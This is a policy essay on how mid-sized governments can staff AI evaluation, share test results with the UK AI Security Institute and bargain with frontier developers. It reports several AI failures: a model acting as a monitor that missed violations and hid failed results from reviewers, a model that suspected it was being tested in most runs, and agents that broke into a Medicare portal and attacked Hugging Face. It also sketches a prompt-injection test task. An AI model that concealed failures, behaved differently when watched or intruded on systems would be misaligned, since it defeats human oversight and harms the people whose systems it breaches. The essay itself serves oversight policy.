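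**A small team** gives a government the most control. The government can choose what to test, repeat the work when a new model appears and keep the results private. The weakness is turnover. If a quarter of the staff leave each year, a team of 15 has to replace about four people. It therefore needs two people for each skill, such as building a secure test environment or analysing results, even if each of them spends part of the week on other work.

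**A shared institute** spreads the cost of scarce specialists across its members, as regional aviation bodies do. The members have to agree in advance whose languages and systems it will test first and who will see the results. If five countries share 15 specialists and each wants a month-long test of its health service in the same spring, some will have to wait.

Sharing staff is easier to arrange than sharing an institute. Britain's May 2026 agreement with Australia includes staff exchanges, according to MLex's *UK, Australia announce AI security partnership* (2026). A country that sends an evaluator to AISI loses a year of that person's work but should get back someone with much more experience of frontier models. If the evaluator decides to stay in London, the exchange will have worsened the shortage at home.

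**Outside evaluators** suit a government that needs a large test only occasionally. For one such test in late 2024, Singapore's media and technology regulator worked with the non-profit Humane Intelligence rather than hiring a permanent team. They looked for harmful answers across Asia-Pacific languages and cultures. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) reports that the exercise produced a method that other countries could use and data for new benchmarks.

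Local universities can also do some of this work cheaply. A South African team described by Adan and colleagues collected more than 115,000 social media posts in five southern African languages and used them to test how well models recognise sentiment. The team had no dedicated funding and relied on university computers, paid cloud services and volunteers. Other African projects depended on free computing credits from AI companies. One of them, IrokoBench, had to combine five short-term sources of support, with no guarantee that the team could test the next generation of models.

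The AI Evaluator Forum has published minimum conditions for independent tests, and a government could write these conditions into its contracts. Evaluators need enough access to the model, enough computing power and time, and the freedom to choose their methods and present their findings. The government still needs some officials who know what to ask the contractor for, as the European AI Office does.

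**Relying on another country's results** is the cheapest option, and for some dangers it may be the best. If AISI finds that a model can break into a well-defended company, that finding is useful in Chile or New Zealand too. But someone in each country has to check the test conditions before applying the result. That person should also rerun a few public tests, because a government that never runs tests will gradually lose the ability to judge them.

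### The UK–Germany statement and shared tools

Britain and Germany published a joint statement on AI safety and security on 30 June 2026, three weeks after Germany decided to create its institute. They agreed to share best practice on evaluations, align their research priorities and exchange expertise between their teams. The *UK-Germany joint statement on advanced AI safety and security*, available from the German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce, leaves both countries free to work with others and recognises the European AI Office's role.

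The statement doesn't promise early warnings, private test questions or access to unreleased models, and it doesn't set a number of exchanges or a budget. It could still help Germany a great deal, because a new institute most lacks methods and experienced colleagues. But a German official can't use it to demand AISI's findings on an unreleased model, and the developer's agreement with AISI might forbid sharing them.

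Similar agreements are becoming more common. France and Germany announced closer cooperation in July, and Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026) followed on 13 October. Such agreements are easy to sign, so a better measure of their value would be how many people the partners have exchanged and how many results they have shared with each other before publication.

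Shared software is already saving countries work. Besides AISI's Inspect, a new team can use Moonshot, the free software Singapore used to run the joint language tests. Singapore published the prompts and scoring methods from the second test alongside it. In June 2026, AISI released a benchmark in five languages that checks whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when asked. A country could translate the benchmark into its own language within weeks.

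Tests of agents are harder to translate. In the July 2025 exercise, the countries had to adapt about 1,000 software tools as well as 1,200 tasks, and an agent could fail simply because a name had changed in the task but not in the matching tool. Most teams began with machine translation and still needed people to correct it. Countries that use free software need fewer engineers, but they still need native speakers who understand the test.

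### A country with 15 technical posts

A hypothetical country with three official languages and no frontier developer has money for 15 technical posts. It must decide whether to concentrate on general dangerous abilities, such as hacking and weapons development, or on how AI works in its own languages, public services and infrastructure.

A core team for general tests, of the size suggested for the European AI Office, would fill eight to twelve of the 15 posts, leaving three to seven for everything else. The team's tests would also be smaller than AISI's and would probably start later, since developers have less reason to give it early access.

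For a country choosing what to test, how much its own test would add matters more than the size of the danger. No foreign institute is likely to test the country's tax assistant, so a local test there would add information. There is still a serious argument for general tests, because a model that helps someone make a biological weapon could do far more damage than one that gives bad tax advice in a minority language. But a team with fewer staff and less computing power than AISI will probably miss any dangerous ability that AISI has missed, unless it tries a different method. Otherwise, its test will probably just confirm what AISI has already found.

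The country should therefore do most of the local work itself and borrow most of the general work. One reasonable division is:

| Posts | Its own work | What it borrows |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Test AI in local languages and public services | Tasks and scoring guides to adapt |
| 3 | Test risks to national infrastructure | Partners' test designs and security advice |
| 3 | Check foreign results and run short tests of open-weight models | Full tests of dangerous abilities |
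| 2 | Build and secure test environments | Inspect, Moonshot and sandbox tools |
| 2 | Design studies and analyse results | Outside reviewers for major findings |

Suppose the tax office wants an agent that reads taxpayers' emails and updates their records. The five language and services specialists would first get the same model, tools and settings the tax office plans to use. With tax officials, they would write realistic tasks, including an email with a hidden instruction to send the writer another person's records. They would run the tasks in all three languages and have native speakers review what the agent did before seeing an automated judge's verdict. If the agent leaked records in one language, the tax office could delay its use in that language or limit which records it could open.

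A small team could review the results of such a test. If it gave one model 156 tasks in each of the three languages, it would have 468 records to read. Two independent reviewers, each spending ten minutes on every record, would need 156 hours in total, or about four weeks of work for one person. Writing the tasks would take longer, but the team could reuse many of them with the next model if it kept them private.

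The three infrastructure specialists would work with the national cybersecurity agency on systems that foreign testers are unlikely to examine, such as the software that runs the country's payment system. They should attack an isolated copy and monitor the attack live, because even AISI lost control of agents during a cyber test. They can learn from AISI's results what kind of attack to expect, but not whether their own system would withstand it.

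Cutting the three general evaluators would be a mistake, even though their posts are the easiest to cut because partners do most of the testing in their field. They are the ones who would notice that a foreign result came from a low token limit, or that a new open-weight model deserved a closer look. In an emergency, they could also direct some of their 12 colleagues.

Other countries should divide the posts differently. A government with strong weapons laboratories could offer partners a biological or chemical test they lack in exchange for other results. One whose partners refuse to share anything would need to do more general testing itself, even if only modestly. A country whose public services barely use AI could assign fewer people to those services at first and move more there as use grows.

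### The risks of borrowed results

Foreign institutes choose their tests to meet their own governments' needs. NIST (2026), which houses the American institute, announced in February that the institute would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. That is normal for a government body, but a shared method may therefore suit American companies better than a small country's hospitals. AISI has also moved away from work on bias, so a country that wants to know whether an AI benefits system treats minorities fairly will have to find another evaluator or run its own tests.

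Secrecy makes it harder for a government to use another country's test results. AISI keeps its high-risk tasks private, so a government that relies on its results has to trust conclusions it can't reproduce. Wählisch notes that a company can cite government testing without disclosing what the testers found or how it responded. An official who sees "tested by AISI" in a sales document should ask AISI what it tested rather than treat the phrase as approval.

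Partners could agree to share a short technical summary of each evaluation even when they keep the test tasks secret. It would list the model version, token limit, number of attempts, safeguards, languages and the testers' confidence in the result. An experienced evaluator could often use this to tell whether the result applied to the version a hospital was about to buy.

Dependence on foreign partners is the hardest risk to remove. Pralle and colleagues write that Germany will depend substantially on what those partners are willing to share until its institute has its own capacity. The partners in turn depend on developers. When the US government asked companies in September 2026 to keep new models from AISI, any country that relied on AISI for early findings risked losing those findings, even though it had no part in the dispute.

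Using two foreign sources of evaluations helps only if they get access to models independently. The British and French institutes could both lose access to an American model on the same day. A small country is better protected if one source tests closed models and another concentrates on open-weight ones.

Better terms for joint tests would also reduce dependence within the network. Adan and colleagues want every participant to receive models and computing power directly, lead at least one part of the work, and keep the right to publish separately and reuse the tools it helped to build. They also want written terms and access that lasts several years. Kenya could start with the ten fraud tasks it has already written. With a model, some computing time and permission to rerun the tasks, it could test the next generation of agents in Kiswahili without waiting for Singapore to organise another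 joint test.

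## Using expertise in negotiation and policy

A government that has tested frontier models knows better what to request from the companies that build them. An official without that experience might ask for "early access" and get a supervised session with the customer version a day before launch. An evaluator would ask for a version without safeguards, several weeks to study it and a high token limit, because each of these can change a test's results.

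Evaluators can also recognise weak evidence. A developer might assure a minister that an AI monitor reads everything its agents do and has found little wrong. According to Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as a monitor, and it missed 19% of known safety violations in another model's transcripts. It missed 51% when it could also read that model's written reasoning. Most people would expect the extra information to help, so a minister's adviser would need to know this result to ask what the developer's monitor reads.

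Human review can be just as limited. An automated system at Anthropic flagged about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work, and people looked at about 50 of them, according to ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026). If 1% of the flagged transcripts showed something serious, a random sample of 50 would contain an average of 0.5 serious cases. Reviewers presumably improve those odds by picking the most worrying transcripts, so an evaluator would next ask how they choose.

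Technical staff can then help to write terms that are specific enough to test. A promise to report any unauthorised access to an outside system within 72 hours of discovering it is much easier to test than a promise to share safety information "promptly". But Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies rarely make claims about risk that outsiders can cleanly verify, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. Even a good evaluator can't draft a useful clause that simply requires a model to be safe, so terms about access, time, records and reporting are more realistic.

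A testing body can also offer the developer evaluations in return that the developer can't easily run itself. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued that only governments can run evaluations related to national security, because these require very sensitive knowledge. A company's own testers may know the model better, but they can't usually consult a government's weapons scientists about what would help an attacker.

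### AISI's agreements with developers

Britain signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI in July and Google DeepMind in December. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* commits the two sides to work together to understand and reduce security risks. This "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information with AISI, joint safety research and work on safeguards. The memorandum is voluntary and not legally binding, and OpenAI describes its contents as "non-binding commitments to explore".

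If OpenAI had shared nothing new with AISI, the government would have struggled to show that the company had broken this agreement, because the text sets no deadline, no minimum period of access and no duty to reply to AISI's findings.

DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) provides for closer exchange of technical information with AISI. This memorandum, too, is voluntary, and it contains no financial commitments (DSIT, 2025). In *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, Isaac and Larter (2025) say the partnership focuses on foundational safety and security research.

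Loose agreements can still be useful because they give a company's engineers permission to spend time with government researchers. A developer's lawyers would probably take months to approve anything stricter. AISI was testing models before any of the three memoranda existed, so its access has never depended on them. But when the White House asked companies to hold back new models in September 2026, AISI had no firm promise to invoke.

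The OpenAI memorandum also covers public services and infrastructure, including possible investment in AI Growth Zones, the government's sites for data centres. Tech Policy Press' *UK Deepens Dependence on US Tech with New OpenAI Partnership* criticises the memorandum for increasing reliance on the company. The memorandum also makes negotiation awkward, because ministers want both OpenAI's money and its candour. A minister hoping to announce a data centre next month has a reason not to press the company hard about a disappointing safety test.

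### Findings that led to fixes

In March 2026 Kanishka Narayan told the UK Parliament in a written answer that AISI had found many vulnerabilities that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic fixed before release. OpenAI had reported in September 2025 that AISI sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and that some led to engineering fixes. Anthropic wrote the same month that tests by British and American government teams had led it to restructure some of its safeguards.

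This is the clearest evidence that AISI's expertise changes what developers do, but it mostly concerns safeguards, which a company can often repair without delaying a launch. A finding that required a six-month delay would be a much harder test of AISI's influence, and there is no public case of one.

Fixes can also fail, so AISI could show more by publishing annual totals of the weaknesses it reported, those the developer fixed before release, and the fixes that survived a second attack. If the developer fixed 30 of 40 reported weaknesses but only 15 of the fixes held, the first two figures alone would give too favourable a picture. An attacker could not learn from these totals how to get past a safeguard.

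### Other sources of bargaining power

Good evaluators help a government decide what to ask of a developer, but the developer may need another incentive to agree. The table lists the main incentives a middle power can offer or withhold.

| Source | What a government could seek | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Market access | Tests and incident reports before a product goes on sale | The developer may launch elsewhere first |
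| Data centres | Reliable model access in return for sites and electricity | Other countries compete for the same investment |
| Chip-supply inputs | Assured supplies of chips or models | Washington may retaliate |
| Procurement | Contract terms on testing, records and model changes | One government is a small customer |
| Joint action | Any of these on a larger scale | Each member may gain from a separate deal |

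Chip-supply inputs are potentially the most powerful source of leverage. According to Brookings, American technology depends on Europe, Japan and South Korea for optics, wafers, memory and lithography machines, which print circuits on chips. Brookings advises against using these inputs to apply pressure, since that would invite the confrontation middle powers want to avoid. The United States could respond with new licence conditions on advanced chips or stricter terms in cloud contracts. Japan's Noetra project, which is developing models for robots, would be exposed to such a response because it plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors.

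Brookings prefers binding, reciprocal procurement, in which several governments commit to buying from one another's suppliers. Governments could also set joint terms for American developers. The hypothetical developer described earlier earned £800 million of its £20 billion revenue in Britain, or 4%. If ten countries that each provided that share insisted on the same tests, 40% of its revenue would be at stake. Any of the ten could then try to get new models sooner by dropping the requirement, so the group would have to agree in advance how to respond if a member did.

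Washington may also discourage such groups. Brookings cites a Reuters report on a draft State Department letter about Pax Silica, an American-led agreement on AI supply chains. Under the draft, members can't also take part in "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with those of the United States. The apparent target was a Chinese organisation, but the wording could cover a group of middle powers with no link to China. Reuters could not establish whether officials would send the letter.

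### Can middle powers influence frontier development?

Leicht argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that middle powers should stop trying to steer frontier development. In Leicht's view, a foreign law works on American developers only until it becomes burdensome, when they can ask their own government to intervene. Leverage from consumer markets works best when it attracts little notice. Officials once had time to build up rules before anyone powerful objected, but AI now gets too much political attention for that. Leicht also expects international agreements to fail, because the United Nations can't impose limits that a major power rejects.

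Leicht adds that these attempts do harm because they lead American politicians to associate AI safety with foreign control, and make governments of middle powers sceptical of a movement that asks them to put a global cause ahead of their national interests. Leicht recommends work on defending against AI-assisted crime and attacks, and on protecting economies that might lose income to American developers.

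Access to good models is the other half of the strategy. Leicht's *Import Imperatives* proposes that governments negotiate long-term supply agreements with several developers, because ordinary subscriptions give a country little protection. The essay distinguishes between rising prices, restricted supply and a complete cut-off, since each calls for a different defence. A country that fears price rises needs to be able to switch suppliers. One that fears a cut-off also needs its own secure computing for essential uses and a less capable fallback model from a trusted ally.

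The American export controls of June 2026 made the risk of losing access to AI models less hypothetical. Anthropic suspended two models for everyone because, as Brookings explains, it couldn't check users' nationality in real time. A hospital that relied on one of them would have needed a replacement that day.

Others see more room for collective influence. Brookings notes that access to the European market has already changed how large American technology companies behave. In September 2026, several heads of state issued a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. In *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement*, Brakel (2026) responded for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, by calling for direct pressure on developers.

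A middle power can also influence others by example. In May 2026 The New York Times reported that the Trump administration was considering vetting models under rules that somewhat resembled the British approach. American officials had their own reasons to want such rules, so AISI may have influenced the rules' design more than the decision to consider them. Even so, Leicht's argument is mainly about pressure and largely leaves out this kind of influence.

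Leicht's argument is persuasive for the largest decisions. No middle power is known to have made an American developer stop training a model. OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training in 2026, but Cotra describes this as a response to incidents involving their own models. Middle powers have had more success with smaller requests, such as asking a developer to fix a weakness before launch.

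Leicht also warns that safety organisations have too few capable people to pursue both global rules and national resilience. This trade-off is less severe for evaluators than for campaigners, because someone who can test an agent for a tax office can also check whether a supplier's replacement model is adequate, or tell a trade negotiator whether a promised safeguard works. The supply agreements that Leicht recommends would also need people with these skills.

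### The Australian Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

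The Australian Government was still setting up its AI safety institute in late May, but more model evaluators would probably not have stopped the breach. The agent belonged to a foreign company, and Australian testers would have needed access to the model and a reason to test that behaviour before June. Security engineers watching the portal had a better chance of noticing an intruder, whether human or AI.

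If OpenAI knew about the breach in June, a law requiring reports within 72 hours might have cut the delay from about three months to three days. The law would have made no difference if the company found out only in September. That is plausible, because OpenAI learned of its agents' July attack on Hugging Face from the victim, according to ai-monitor. A developer that doesn't monitor its agents will have little to report, so a reporting duty needs to come with a duty to keep logs and check them.

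Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require essential services, data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT to report serious attacks within 24 hours, according to the Prime Minister's Office. Such rules work well when the victim notices an attack. The Medicare case suggests that developers should also have to warn anyone their agents have attacked. On 4 September the chair of the House of Commons science committee asked ministers what reporting requirements applied to incidents like the Hugging Face attack, and whether they were adequate.

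Experts become more useful once a report arrives. They would ask for the agent's instructions and full transcript, find out whether it had copied any data, and check whether other agents with the same settings had reached other government systems. An official who received only a short account of a "minor" breach might file it without investigating.

A reporting duty would therefore probably have helped Australia more than extra evaluators, although a few specialists would have made the report much more valuable. Australia could write the duty into its contracts with OpenAI without waiting for a new law, but those contracts would protect only the systems they mention.

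### From AISI's letter to the Manchester Compact

On 29 November 2026 AISI's directors sent Andy Burnham a four-page letter about the use of AI to build AI. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) combined AISI's own tests with figures from the companies. Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI reported that each of its researchers directed agents that did almost six eight-hour days of work per working day, up from half a day at the start of the year.

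AISI tested whether people could supervise all this work. GPT-6.2 Astra had missed other models' violations and hidden failed results from reviewers. In 85% of test runs, it suspected that it was being tested, although the testers had tried to disguise this. De Zoete and Burnikell concluded that nobody has reliable evidence that current safety methods would work for much more capable systems.

The next day Burnham quoted the letter to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister. The Straits Times reports that he read out its main conclusion, including the words "though remain highly uncertain". He also told MPs that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published the same day, is more restrained. It explains that people still set research priorities and that progress could slow as well as speed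 up.

Burnham then called for international agreement on four principles, which he wants the G20 to adopt as the Manchester Compact. The last column below gives examples of terms that evaluators could check, but these examples are not part of his proposal.

| Principle | What Burnham proposed | A term that evaluators could check |
|---|---|---|
| Control | People can tell when AI goes wrong and step in | Staff can stop all of a developer's agents within a set time in an unannounced drill |
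| Transparency | Developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly | Developers report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Independent verification | Outside experts can check how developers manage risks | Evaluators get each model at least 30 days before release |
| AI for good | AI serves science and medicine, and bad actors can't obtain it | Developers retest safeguards after every major update |

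The fourth principle is the hardest to turn into a test, because retesting safeguards covers only part of it. Burnham has asked AISI to publish details of proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami on 14 and 15 December. That gives technical staff a chance to influence the wording before diplomats settle on something vaguer.

The policy drew on more than the letter. Burnham had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November, the day before the letter was dated, and his office referred to conversations with AISI over several days. Officials would normally need more than a day to prepare four principles and a new Cabinet committee. AISI had probably given much of the advice earlier, and the letter let Burnham present it to MPs in public.

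AISI clearly influenced what the prime minister said, and it may have influenced how the government organises its work on AI. The announcement didn't require developers to do anything. Burnham hopes for a G20 agreement during Britain's presidency but accepts that the world can't wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every five months, it will be about five times greater by then (2^(12/5) ≈ 5.3).

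A better sign of influence would be a developer giving AISI something it had previously refused, such as records of how it uses unreleased models in its own research. De Zoete and Burnikell had to rely on the companies' figures for automated research because AISI can't measure it from outside. If the next letter contains AISI's own measurements, the government will have gained access to information inside the companies as well as a stronger speech.

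### Partner and adviser

AISI says it works with leading companies on safety and informs policymakers about risks. The two roles support each other, because the companies give AISI information that ministers need, and its closeness to ministers gives companies a reason to work with it. The roles can also conflict, because a developer may share less if its test results end up in a letter to the prime minister, and AISI may soften a warning to protect its access to developers.

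The November letter gives some reassurance because it names OpenAI's newest model, which OpenAI had voluntarily let AISI test, and describes that model's failures in detail. But outsiders can't see what the directors left out, or whether they would be as blunt about a company that had just threatened to withdraw. A written term in each access agreement could help by allowing AISI to tell ministers anything it finds and giving the developer a short period to correct factual errors before publication.

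Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI is well placed to act as an honest broker in technical disputes, because neither the United States nor China created it. They also call its technical staff its most critical asset and warn against overstretching them. Burnham has since offered those staff to other countries and to companies that want evaluations, and has asked AISI to draft international standards. Some of the same people may therefore help write a standard, assist a company in meeting it and advise ministers on whether the company has done so. Assigning the last job to a separate group would reduce this conflict of interest, but that group would need its own experienced evaluators.
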